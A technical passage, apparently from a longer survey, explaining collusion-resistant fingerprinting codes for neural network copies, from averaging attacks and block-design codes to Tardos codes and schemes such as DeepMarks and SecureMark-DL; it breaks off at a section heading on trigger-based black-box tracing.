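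No published scheme found so far applies asymmetric fingerprinting to neural networks, perhaps partly because of how existing methods mark weights. With a suitable form of encryption, an owner can add encrypted numbers she cannot read, so she could in principle add a code to a model's weights without seeing it. But DeepMarks retrains the network for each code, and retraining on encrypted weights would take far more computation than addition. When Uchida and colleagues edited weights directly instead, accuracy fell noticeably. The owner also couldn't test the finished copy, because she must never see it.

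The length of the signature is another obstacle. Pfitzmann and Waidner suggest that the buyer could encrypt the signature and give the encrypted version to the seller, so that only the key has to be embedded. But even a key is commonly at least 128 bits long, while most of the DeepMarks tests embedded 31 bits and the image generators 48. The seller must also recover every bit of the key, so the code needs extra bits to correct errors. Because their constructions were still so complex, Pfitzmann and Waidner regarded them mainly as proof that such schemes could exist.

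*ZK-Trace* is the closest scheme for models. Each station has a secret credential and can prove this without revealing it. But the credential belongs to a public mark in the shared model, which identifies the participants. The server chooses and embeds a separate code to trace leaks, so it still has every marked copy. Karim and colleagues say that holding the server to account would require further evidence, including authenticated delivery of each copy.

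## What happens when users average their copies, and codes built to expose them

Two users with differently marked copies of a model can combine the weights and leak the result. The simplest method is to average each weight in one copy with the corresponding weight in the other. This averaging attack requires no training data, no knowledge of the codes and very little computing. If the model's owner then searches her codebook for an exact match, she will usually find none.

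### Why the averaged model works and still carries a trace

Averaging two separately trained networks usually gives a useless one. The third filter in one network may respond to edges and the third filter in the other to patches of colour, and their mean does neither job. Fingerprinted copies don't have this problem, because the owner makes them all by briefly retraining one finished network. Each copy differs only slightly from that network, so their average does too.

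Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three users, who averaged only the marked layer. User 1 put the averaged layer into his copy. The result classified 92.14% of test images correctly, against 92.03% for a fingerprinted copy and 91.85% for the original model. This was an easy test of accuracy, since every other layer still came from a single copy. It would also have hidden user 1 poorly, because an owner who had kept all the copies could have recognized the other layers as his. Careful colluders would average every layer, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for that.

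The averaged copy carries a trace because every step from the weights to the scores is linear. If $K$ users average their copies, each score is therefore the mean of the scores that their separate copies would give:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \text{colluders}} b_{ij}.$$

As before, $b_{ij}$ is the sign at position $i$ of user $j$'s code, and the formula assumes that the owner embedded the codes exactly. If users 6 and 7 of the seven-user codebook average their copies, the owner gets these scores:

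| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| User 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit read with a threshold of 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score keeps its full strength where the two codes agree and falls to zero where they differ. The owner reads 1100000, which is not any user's code. Whether she can trace it to users 6 and 7 depends on how she chose the codebook.

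### One direction for each user

The simplest scheme, known as orthogonal fingerprints, gives each user a separate secret vector, so user $j$'s fingerprint is $f_j = u_j$. User 11's copy scores 1 in direction 11 and 0 in all the others. If $K$ users average their copies, each colluder's score falls to $1/K$ and everyone else's stays at 0.

If scores had no errors, the owner could set a threshold just above zero and catch any number of colluders. Real scores do contain errors, and the colluders' scores shrink toward the size of those errors as the group grows. In the 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested orthogonal fingerprints for 30 users on the MNIST network. When users 5, 10 and 15 averaged their copies, a threshold of 0.3 identified all three and nobody else. When seven users averaged theirs, their expected scores were only 1/7, or about 0.14, and the researchers' threshold led to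 a false accusation against user 30. No other threshold would have caught all seven without accusing an innocent user.

The number of colluders an owner can handle therefore depends on the size of the errors and on how many innocent users she has to clear. Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, worked this out for marks in images and similar data. In one example, the mark covers 10,000 values and is as strong as the noise. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 1, a single leaker scores about 100 and each of $K$ colluders about $100/K$. They required at least an 80% chance of catching one colluder and at most a 0.1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. The owner could meet both conditions against up to 46 colluders among 75 users, but only 28 among 10,000, because more innocent users require a higher threshold.

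She could instead aim to catch half of the colluders and accept flagging 1% of innocent users. The threshold is then 2.33, which half of the colluders exceed as long as there are no more than 43 of them. With 10,000 users and 43 colluders, though, her list would contain about 100 innocent people and 21 or 22 colluders. That might help an investigation, but it wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse anyone on the list.

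Orthogonal fingerprints also need one position for every user.

### Codes whose shared bits identify the colluders

In *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003) proposed codes for images that address both problems. As in DeepMarks, which adopted these codes, each fingerprint is a signed sum of all the secret vectors. After averaging, a score stays at +1 only where every colluder has a 1. The owner can therefore set a high threshold and read every lower score as 0, which gives the logical AND of the colluders' codes. An anti-collusion code with resilience $K$ is a codebook in which every group of up to $K$ users produces a different AND.

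To build one, they used a structure from combinatorics called a balanced incomplete block design. A $(v,k,1)$ design is a collection of blocks, each containing $k$ of the $v$ positions, chosen so that every pair of positions occurs together in exactly one block. Each block belongs to one user, whose code has 0s at the positions in his block and 1s elsewhere. There are $v(v-1)/2$ pairs of positions, and each block uses up $k(k-1)/2$ of them, so the number of users is

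$$n = \frac{v(v-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

The seven-user codebook is a (7,3,1) design. It has 21 pairs of positions and three pairs in each block, which makes seven users.

The resilience is $k-1$. Two blocks can't have two positions in common, because that pair would then occur twice, so each colluder shares at most one 0 with any given innocent user. Up to $k-1$ colluders can together share at most $k-1$ of that user's $k$ zeros. At any remaining 0, all the colluders have a 1, and so does the string that the owner reads. She can clear him because his copy would have put a 0 there if he had colluded.

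This gives her a simple procedure, which Liu and colleagues' book sets out as an algorithm. She starts with every user under suspicion and, for each extracted 1, clears every user whose code has a 0 at that position. For the string 1100000, the 1 at position 1 clears users 1, 2 and 3, and the 1 at position 2 clears users 1, 4 and 5, leaving only users 6 and 7. The procedure identifies every other pair too, because each of the 21 pairs of users produces a different one of the 21 seven-bit strings with exactly two 1s.

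The method fails with three colluders. Users 4, 5, 6 and 7 all have a 1 at position 1, but at every other position, any three of them include at least one user with a 0. The owner therefore reads 1000000 whether any three of them collude or all four do. She can clear users 1, 2 and 3, but if she accuses the other four, one of them may be innocent. Of the 35 possible groups of three, 28 leave her with one innocent suspect. The other seven, such as users 1, 2 and 3, give 0000000, which clears nobody and is also what she would read from an unmarked model.

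### What the DeepMarks simulations add

Chen and colleagues ran most of their collusion tests with a (31,6,1) design, which has 31 users and a resilience of five. For each group size, the preprint reports 10,000 random draws of colluders. With up to five colluders, the owner found all of them and accused nobody else. With larger groups, the share of colluders she found fell, levelling off at 19.35%. A (13,4,1) design worked for up to three colluders, as the theory predicts.

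The 19.35% figure is 6/31, which is what guessing would give. Once enough users have averaged their copies, every position has a 0 in at least one of their codes, and the owner reads 31 zeros. The smallest groups that could produce this string have six members, who all have a 0 at the same position. There are 31 such groups, one for each position, and every user belongs to six of them. If the owner picks one of these groups at random, each user has a 6/31 chance of being in it, guilty or not. Chen and colleagues say that they averaged over all the groups that could produce the string. The figure would have been much higher if they had included larger groups, so they probably considered only the smallest.

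The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost the same, because once the owner has read every bit correctly, the outcome depends only on the codebook. The block-design argument already guarantees success for every group of up to five users. The experiments add evidence that the scores of averaged copies were accurate enough for the owner to read the bits correctly.

The comparison with orthogonal fingerprints is less informative, because the two kinds of mark differed in strength as well as design. An orthogonal fingerprint $u_j$ has length 1, while a coded fingerprint, which is a sum of 31 such vectors with plus and minus signs, has length $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. The target signal in the weights was therefore much larger for the coded fingerprint. Coding also doesn't prevent dilution. If one of $K$ colluders has a 0 at some position and the others have 1s, the score is $1 - 2/K$, which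 the owner must distinguish from a score of 1. The difference is 0.4 for five colluders and 0.2 for ten.

The 2019 paper also compares DeepMarks with giving each of 31 customers a separate watermark of the type that Uchida and colleagues devised. In the test where users 1, 2 and 3 averaged the marked layer, the owner identified them 100% of the time with DeepMarks and 3.84% of the time with the separate watermarks.

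The second figure is a poor measure of how well the watermarks could identify colluders. Uchida's method had no procedure for finding them, so Chen and colleagues had the owner pick at random from all the groups that fit the extracted string. The owner could do much better by checking which users' codes are closest to that string. If three random codes are equally strong, the sign of their average matches each colluder's bit three-quarters of the time and an innocent user's bit half the time. With the 256-bit messages in Uchida's main tests, that would mean about 192 matches for a colluder and 128 for an innocent user, with a standard deviation of only eight. The comparison still shows that three users can make the separate watermarks useless to an owner who guesses.

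### The saving in code length

Block designs are attractive partly because a short code can serve many users. An earlier version of the 2003 paper, a report also called *Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting for Multimedia*, puts the number of secret vectors at about the square root of the number of users, for a fixed number of colluders. The designs in the DeepMarks papers lack this advantage because they have exactly as many positions as users.

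| Design | Positions | Users | Colluders it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,3,1) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| (13,4,1) | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| (31,6,1) | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| (133,12,1) | 133 | 133 | 11 |
| (16,4,1) | 16 | 20 | 3 |
| (61,3,1) | 61 | 610 | 2 |
| (156,6,1) | 156 | 806 | 5 |

If a code has as many positions as there are users, the owner could instead use a much simpler one, in which user 1 has a 0 only at position 1, user 2 only at position 2, and so on. Each 0 in the extracted string then identifies a colluder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their book that the (7,3,1) code is no shorter than this trivial one and withstands fewer colluders. The same is true of the 31-user code. With a threshold of 0.85 and accurate scores, the trivial code would identify up to 13 colluders who average equally, because $1 - 2/13$ is just below 0.85.

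The block design does tolerate misread bits better than the trivial code when few users collude. If a single user leaks his copy, at least five positions in the (31,6,1) code clear each innocent user, so one misread bit doesn't matter, whereas in the trivial code only one position clears him. The advantage shrinks with each additional colluder, and with five, an innocent user may have only one position that clears him, as in the trivial code.

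The (16,4,1) code, which Liu and colleagues tested on images, saves a few bits. The last two rows of the table show larger designs. Standard constructions that the preprint mentions would give 806 users a 156-bit code with the same resilience as the 31-user code, and a layer with 576 averaged weights could hold it. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a code, so their experiments don't show whether the saving holds in practice.

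Even with the saving, a code that resists collusion must be much longer than the random 64-bit code that would be enough if users only acted alone. For a million users, the formula for $n$ gives about 5,500 positions with five colluders and about 10,500 with ten.

The (133,12,1) row corrects another error. The 2019 paper gives its largest design as (133,11,1), which cannot exist. Each position must be paired exactly once with each of the other 132. With $k = 11$, each block containing a position pairs it with ten others, so the position would have to be in 13.2 blocks. With $k = 12$, each block pairs it with 11 others, so it is in exactly 12 blocks. Chen and colleagues therefore probably used (133,12,1), which has a resilience of 11.

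### Unequal shares

The simulations assume that all colluders contribute equally, but users can mix their copies in any proportions. Suppose colluder $j$ contributes a share $a_j$, with the shares adding up to 1. At each position, let $q_i$ be the combined share of the colluders who have a 0 there. The score is then

$$s_i = (1 - q_i) - q_i = 1 - 2q_i.$$

With a threshold of 0.85, the owner reads a 1 whenever $q_i$ is less than 0.075, so a colluder who contributes less than 7.5% of the average cannot produce a 0 on his own.

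If users 6 and 7 mix their copies 95 to 5, the scores are 1, 1, −0.9, −1, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. The owner reads 1100110, which is user 6's code, and concludes that user 6 acted alone. The user who does the mixing can therefore keep his own share small so that the owner blames only his partner.

Innocent users are still safe if the group is within the code's resilience. Where every colluder has a 1, $q_i$ is zero regardless of their shares, so the 1s that clear innocent users remain. The owner will also catch at least one colluder. In a group of five, at least one member contributes 20% or more, and all of that member's 0s will show. But she can no longer count on catching everyone. She may not find an exact match for the string, because two small contributors can together produce a 0 that neither could produce alone. In that case, she has to clear users one position at a time instead of searching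 for a group whose AND matches the string.

Colluders can escape detection if they subtract copies as well as add them. In the (31,6,1) code, every two users share exactly one 0. Three users who don't all share the same 0 can add the first two copies and subtract the third. At the position where only users 1 and 3 have a 0, the score is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the owner reads a 1 and clears both of them. At the position where only users 2 and 3 have a 0, the score is again 1, which clears user 2. The innocent users are cleared as usual, so no suspects remain, even though a group of three is well below the limit of five. The mixed model would still be the original network with fairly small changes, so it might work well, but the DeepMarks papers test only equal averages.

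### Using the scores instead of the bits

Much of this weakness comes from turning the scores into bits. All the groups that gave 1000000 in the seven-user example have different scores:

| Colluders | Scores at positions 1 to 7 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, −⅓, −⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓ | 1000000 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 1, −⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, ⅓ | 1000000 |
| 4, 6, 7 | 1, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1000000 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | 1000000 |
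| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1000000 |

An owner who keeps the scores has seven equations for seven unknown shares. For this code the equations have a single solution, so with accurate scores she can calculate each user's exact share. The same holds for the 31-user code, and it doesn't matter how many users colluded or whether they subtracted copies. If each score has an independent error of about 0.05, the error in each share is about 0.01, which is small compared with the 0.1 share of each of ten equal colluders. The limit of five colluders therefore comes from the threshold, since the 31 scores contain enough information to identify more.

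This calculation works only if the code has at least as many positions as users. With fewer, different sets of shares can give the same scores, so the owner has to look for a small group of users that fits the scores well.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the owner treats the highest score as a 1 and clears the users who have a 0 in that position. She repeats this with the next highest score, and stops when another step would make the observed scores less likely. In the second, she builds a list of suspects without first deciding which bits are 1s. She keeps adding the user who makes the observed scores most likely, until adding another no longer makes them more likely. Chen and colleagues mention both methods but chose a fixed threshold.

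A fixed threshold is also hard to set when the scores are noisy. Liu and colleagues simulated groups of three colluders with the (16,4,1) code and tried three thresholds. The higher thresholds caught more of the colluders but also put more innocent users under suspicion, because a higher threshold leaves fewer 1s in the extracted string and the owner then clears fewer people, whether guilty or innocent.

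### Group codes in SecureMark-DL

Considering who is likely to collude with whom can also narrow the search. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2004) applied this idea to media files in *Group-oriented fingerprinting for multimedia forensics*. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) brought it to neural networks in *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification*. Their system, SecureMark-DL, builds on the DeepMarks embedding loss and adds a code for the customer's social group.

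Each fingerprint has two parts. The first is a 60-bit group code, which the seller computes from a table of which customers are in contact. Customers with similar contacts get similar codes. The second identifies the individual with two separate 121-bit codes, each from a (121,11,1) design with 132 code-vectors and a resilience of ten. To trace a leak, the seller reads the group code first, treats everyone in the matching community as a suspect, and uses the identity codes to find the colluders among them.

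In the seven-user example, an owner who reads 1000000 and knows that the colluders belong to the same community as users 5, 6 and 7 can rule out user 4, whom the code alone could not clear. But the method assumes that people collude mainly within their own communities. Xu and colleagues support this with a study of cooperation among hunter-gatherers, which is weak evidence about companies that buy image classifiers. If the assumption is wrong, innocent members of a suspected community may be wrongly accused.

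In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues identified every colluder in groups of up to ten and accused no innocent customers. The scores must have been very accurate, because a single 0 among ten colluders lowers the score only to 0.8, and their threshold is 0.85. They report these results for the (121,11,1) code, which serves 132 customers on its own.

To serve more customers, they give each one a pair of codes, one from each codebook. That makes 132 × 132 = 17,424 possible customers (the paper prints 17,421), and they claim the system still withstands ten colluders. But the pairs introduce an ambiguity that neither codebook has by itself. Suppose one customer has code 1 from both books and another has code 2 from both. If they average their copies, the seller finds codes 1 and 2 in both halves of the identity code. She would find the same if one colluder had code 1 from the first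 book and code 2 from the second, and the other had the reverse. The scores can't distinguish the two pairs of colluders, because their averages are identical. With ten colluders whose codes all differ in each half, 100 customers would fit, and 90 of them could be innocent.

The seller might be able to use the group code to decide between the candidates if they belong to different communities and the code is still readable after averaging. Xu and colleagues didn't test this. They measured how well group codes of 15 to 60 bits preserved the links between people in data from Facebook, Twitter and Google networks, and found that longer codes did better. Much of the code should survive averaging if the colluders come from one community, because their group codes are similar. But averaging codes from different communities may produce one that matches none of them, which could lead the seller to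 start her search among people who had nothing to do with the leak.

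## Codes that do not depend on how the copies were mixed

Block-design codes identify colluders only if the colluders mix their copies roughly as the owner expects, so that she reads a 1 only where every colluder's code has a 1. Colluders can prevent this by taking different layers from different copies.

Suppose an owner stores positions 1 to 3 of the seven-user code in one layer and positions 4 to 7 in another. Users 6 and 7, whose codes are 1100110 and 1110001, combine the first layer from user 7's copy with the second from user 6's. The owner reads 1110110. The 1s at positions 1 and 2 rule out the other five users as before, but the 1 at position 3 also rules out user 6, and the 1 at position 5 rules out user 7. This leaves her with no suspects, even though the code should identify any two colluders.

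If users 4, 5 and 6 could choose whose copy to use at each position, they could frame user 7 by assembling that user's code, 1110001.

### The marking assumption

Cryptographers have designed codes that work however the colluders mix their copies, as long as each position in the mixed copy contains a symbol that at least one colluder had there. This condition is called the marking assumption. With three colluders and one position, there are four cases.

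| The colluders' bits | What the mixed copy can show |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the two middle cases, the colluders can choose however they like. They can follow the majority, toss a coin, always choose 1, or try to imitate an innocent user.

Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003), in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, consider colluders who can erase bits as well as alter them. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, argue that erasing makes little difference to a binary code, because the colluders already have both symbols to choose from wherever their copies differ.

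Averaged weights satisfy the marking assumption if the owner embeds the codes exactly and reads each bit from the sign of its score. Where every colluder has a 1, the score stays at +1 even if some of their shares are negative, so the assumption holds under the subtraction attack that lets three users escape the 31-user block design. It also holds when colluders take whole layers from different copies, provided each position of the code lies within one layer. If they choose the source of each weight separately, the owner may misread a bit, because its score depends on all the weights in the layer and the pieces from different copies may not add up to exactly +1 or −1.

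### Why every such code must accept some error

Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, note that under the marking assumption no binary code of fixed length can trace two or more colluders with certainty. An example with three users shows why. Users 1, 2 and 3 of the seven-user code have these strings:

- User 1: 0010111
- User 2: 0101101
- User 3: 0111010

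Taking the bit that at least two of the three users' strings share at each position gives 0111111. Any two of the users could have produced this string, because where their bits agree, the shared bit is the majority bit, and where their bits differ, they can choose the majority bit. An owner who reads this string cannot safely accuse any one of the three, because the other two might have made it without him. The argument works for any three binary strings, however long.

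Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, therefore built codes with a small chance of error, which the owner can reduce by making the code longer. Their basic code for four users, with three positions in each block, looks like this:

| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

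Before marking the copies, the owner shuffles the nine positions into a secret order that is the same for every user. Only user 2's copy has different bits in block 1 than in block 2. If he is not among the colluders, they can't tell which positions belong to which of these two blocks, so any 1s they leave there are split between the blocks at random. If the owner finds far more 1s in block 2 than in block 1, she accuses user 2.

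The colluders can't avoid such a jump. If user 1 isn't among them, block 1 must contain only 0s, and if user 4 isn't, block 3 must contain only 1s, so the number of 1s has to rise somewhere in between. With three positions per block, the rise could be due to chance, so a real code needs many more positions.

Blayer and Tassa give the length of the basic code as proportional to $n^3 \log(n/\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of users and $\varepsilon$ the accepted error. For 1,000 users, $n^3$ alone is a billion. Boneh and Shaw combined the basic code with another code to get a length proportional to $c^4 \log(1/\varepsilon)\log(n/\varepsilon)$ for up to $c$ colluders. The combined code is much shorter if few users collude, but doubling $c$ makes it 16 times longer.

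### Tardos's code

In 2003 Gábor Tardos published a code whose length grows only with the square of the number of colluders. He chose the bits at random, whereas Boneh and Shaw had fixed the pattern of bits and shuffled the positions. Blayer and Tassa give his construction with its original constants. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the accepted chance of accusing any particular innocent user, and let $k$ be $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounded up to a whole number.

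1. The owner sets the length of the code to $m = 100c^2k$.
2. For each position $i$, she chooses a secret bias $p_i$. She picks an angle $r_i$ at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a narrow margin at each end, and sets $p_i = \sin^2 r_i$. The margins keep every bias between $1/(300c)$ and $1 - 1/(300c)$.
3. For each user, she sets the bit at position $i$ to 1 with probability $p_i$ and to 0 otherwise.
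4. When she finds a leaked copy, she goes through the positions where the extracted string has a 1. At each of them, she adds $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$ to the score of every user with a 1, and subtracts $\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)}$ from the score of every user with a 0.
5. She accuses every user whose total exceeds $20ck$.

The sine rule favours biases near 0 or 1. In about two positions out of five, the bias is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so nearly all users have the same bit there. Sharing a rare bit with the leaked copy adds much more to a user's score than sharing a common one.

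The table shows the scores for a made-up code of six positions. Colluder A supplied the 1 at position 1, and colluder B supplied the 1 at position 2 and the 0 at position 5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Colluder A's bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Colluder B's bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Innocent user's bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
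| Extracted string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Colluder A's score | +3 | −1 | +⅓ | – | – | +½ | 2.83 |
| Innocent user's score | −⅓ | +1 | +⅓ | – | – | +½ | 1.50 |

Colluder A and the innocent user each match the extracted string in four places, but the score separates them, mainly because only one user in ten has a 1 in position 1. Six positions are still far too few for an accusation, because chance alone moves an innocent user's score too much. That score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 for each position that counts, so over four such positions it is typically between −2 and +2.

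Colluder B scores 1.50, the same as the innocent user. The two differ only at position 5, which does not count toward Tardos's score because the extracted string has a 0 there. Later versions use a symmetric score that also counts 0s, and a shared 0 adds more when 0s are rare. With this score, colluder B gets 3.00, colluder A 2.33 and the innocent user 1.00.

### Why the choice of mixture hardly matters

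The sine rule also makes the colluders' joint score almost independent of how they mix their copies. Suppose that $x$ of the $c$ colluders have a 1 at some position and that they choose to show a 1. Their scores there add up to

$$x\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} - (c-x)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

To find the expected contribution, Blayer and Tassa weight this sum by $p^x(1-p)^{c-x}$, the probability of those particular bits, and average over the angle $r$. With $p = \sin^2 r$, the weighted sum is the derivative of

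$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^{2x} r \,\cos^{2(c-x)} r.$$

If the colluders disagree, this expression is 0 at both 0 and 90 degrees, so the average is 0 apart from a tiny correction for the margins. Showing a 1 therefore barely changes their expected joint score, and showing a 0 doesn't change it because 0s don't count.

If all of them have a 1, the expression rises from 0 to ½, and the average is $1/\pi$. Nearly all of their joint score comes from these positions, where the marking assumption determines their output. Over the whole code, their expected joint score is about $m/\pi$, or $m/(\pi c)$ each on average. With Tardos's length, that average is $31.8ck$, well above the threshold of $20ck$, so at least one of them should exceed it.

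The code length grows as $c^2$ because a colluder's average score is proportional to $m/c$, while chance variation in an innocent user's score grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. When the number of colluders doubles, the owner needs four times as many positions to keep the same ratio between the two.

Tardos proved that the chance of the owner accusing a particular innocent user is below $\varepsilon$, however many users collude. He also proved that if no more than $c$ users collude, the chance that she accuses none of them is below $\varepsilon^{c/4}$. If the group is larger, she may miss everyone in it. The first guarantee doesn't need the marking assumption, because its proof uses only the fact that an innocent user's bits had no influence on the extracted string. The biases must remain secret, because colluders who knew them could choose their bits to lower their own scores.

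The second guarantee covers identifying only one colluder, whereas a block design identifies the whole group if its members average their copies equally. No code can guarantee identifying every colluder under arbitrary mixing, because the group could leak one member's copy unchanged.

### How long the code has to be

Suppose that an owner has 1,000 users, expects at most five colluders, and accepts a total risk of one in a thousand that she accuses anyone innocent. Because $\varepsilon$ applies to each innocent user separately, she divides the total risk by 1,000 and uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Then $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and

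$$m = 100 \times 5^2 \times 14 = 35{,}000.$$

The threshold is 1,400. Colluders can expect an average of about 2,200, and the standard deviation of an innocent user's score is at most 187. (Tardos wrote out his proof for seven or more colluders and remarked that it extends to four or more.)

Tardos's code is about 200 times longer than a block design with six positions in each block, which also withstands five colluders but needs only about 174 positions for 1,000 users. The extra length lets her limit the risk of a false accusation without guessing how the colluders mixed their copies or how many there were. She can also add users at any time by drawing more strings from the same biases, whereas a block design has a fixed number of codes.

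Part of the code's length comes from caution in the proof. Blayer and Tassa reduced the constant from 100 to 85 by adjusting Tardos's other constants, and to about a quarter of the original by also accepting a larger chance of missing the colluders. In one example, the owner accepts a 75% chance of catching nobody after a single leak, because pirates who keep leaking films would be caught by their fourth leak on average. That reasoning is weaker for a model, because someone may need to leak it only once.

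Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues report in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about a fifth of the original length is enough at typical error rates. In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) combined the symmetric score with Blayer and Tassa's method of proof. The symmetric score doubles the colluders' expected joint score, because positions where they all have a 0 now count too. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more, and that the sufficient constant falls towards $\pi^2/2$, or about 4.93, as the group grows.

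Tardos proved that any binary code must have length at least some constant times $c^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and later researchers showed that the constant is at least 2 for large groups. The table applies these results to the owner with 1,000 users.

| Version | Constant | Bits for 1,000 users and five colluders | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 100 | 35,000 | Proof |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 29,750 | Proof |
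| Laarhoven and de Weger, symmetric score | 23.79 | About 8,200 | Proof |
| Blayer and Tassa, simulations | Usually under 8 | Under 2,800 | Tests with 100 users |
| Symmetric score, large groups | 4.93 | About 1,700 | Limit for large groups, not proved for five |
| Lower bound | 2 | About 700 | Limit for large groups |

The 8,200-bit code is the shortest in the table with a proof that covers five colluders. Blayer and Tassa's simulations suggest that a much shorter code would be enough, but they accepted total false accusation rates of 0.5% to 2%, at least five times the risk in this example. They tested four strategies with groups of 5 to 20 colluders. Always choosing 1 where the copies differed was the most effective against Tardos's original score. This strategy doesn't change the colluders' expected joint score, but more positions count toward each user's score, so innocent users' scores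 vary more and the owner needs a higher threshold.

*On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) proves that, for very large groups, the colluders' best strategy is to copy each position from a randomly chosen member, and the owner's best response is Tardos's sine rule. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes, Revisited* (2013) reports a score that reaches the lower bound of 2 in this limit, almost 60% below the 4.93 of the symmetric score.

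A different choice of biases can help against small groups. Laarhoven and de Weger use a formula from earlier work that gives the best biases for the symmetric score. For five or six colluders, the formula gives only three values, 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89, which the owner uses about equally often.

### A scheme that reads the weights directly

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) puts two marks in each copy of an image classifier. Only the mark that the owner reads through queries uses a Tardos code. The mark in the weights uses orthogonal fingerprints.

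They marked a layer with 73,728 weights and used all of them instead of averaging over the filters. A secret random matrix $D$ turns the list of weights $w$ into 1,000 numbers. User $j$ has a secret vector $s_j$ in this 1,000-dimensional space, at right angles to every other user's vector. The owner measures how closely the 1,000 numbers point in his direction:

$$r_j = \frac{w^T D\, s_j}{\lVert w^T D \rVert}.$$

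This is the cosine of the angle between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. To embed the mark, she adds $e^{-r_j}$ to the training loss. This term falls as the match improves.

If $c$ users average their copies equally, the expected score is $1/\sqrt{c}$ for each colluder and 0 for everyone else. Six colluders would each score about 0.41. The score for a random direction in 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the colluders stand out clearly. The score falls more slowly than it does for the orthogonal fingerprints that Chen and colleagues tested, where it falls as $1/K$, but only because the owner divides by the length of the mixed vector. Dividing also magnifies the noise, so the slower fall gives her no extra evidence.

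Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González avoid turning the scores into bits because that would add noise. If two users mix their copies in a 95 to 5 ratio, their expected scores are 0.999 and 0.053, so the owner can see that one contributed far more. With one dimension per user, this matrix can support at most 1,000 users.

The researchers trained 100 copies of a small network on MNIST, all from the same starting weights, and drew 500 random groups of colluders of each size. The scores separated colluders from innocent users for groups of up to six, the largest size the researchers planned for. The white-box mark lowered average accuracy from 97.64% to 97.53%. In the main tests, the colluders averaged their copies' weights. Preliminary experiments gave similar results when each weight was chosen at random from one of the copies. In their 2026 paper on federated learning, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues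 describe this earlier work as a proof of concept, limited to a shallow network and a simple task.

### Whether a network has room

No experiment described so far has put a Tardos code of the proven length into a network's weights. The longest message, which Li and colleagues embedded in 2,304 averaged weights, was 4,096 bits, about half the length of the 8,200-bit code.

A layer of 73,728 separate weights has more room. It would have about nine weights per bit with the 8,200-bit code and about two with Tardos's original 35,000-bit code. An exact solution almost certainly exists for both, but the longer code would use up nearly half of the layer's degrees of freedom, which might reduce the network's accuracy. The longer code's projection matrix would also have about 2.6 billion entries and take up about ten gigabytes at ordinary precision.

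The owner of a larger network could divide the code among many layers, each with its own smaller matrix. Colluders could still take whole layers from different copies, but that would no longer defeat the code, because each position in the code would come from one of their copies.

The owner may not need such a strong code, however. Tardos's guarantee covers colluders who can choose the symbol at each position, as they could with a film whose scenes are marked separately. A random projection spreads every position over the whole layer, so users who compare their copies see small differences almost everywhere and can't tell which positions differ. As long as they can only average, add or subtract whole layers, an owner who keeps the exact scores can trace them with a much shorter code. The long code becomes more useful when the owner can't see the scores and has to rely on one symbol at a time.

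## Identifying the user from the model's answers

When a leaked model runs behind a website, its owner can usually do only a black-box check, so the code has to be in the model's answers. Image generators can put a code into every picture they make, as Fei and colleagues' generators do, but a classifier should give every user the same correct labels. The classifier's owner therefore needs triggers, which are secret inputs that each copy has been trained to answer in a prescribed way.

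### The same triggers with different answers

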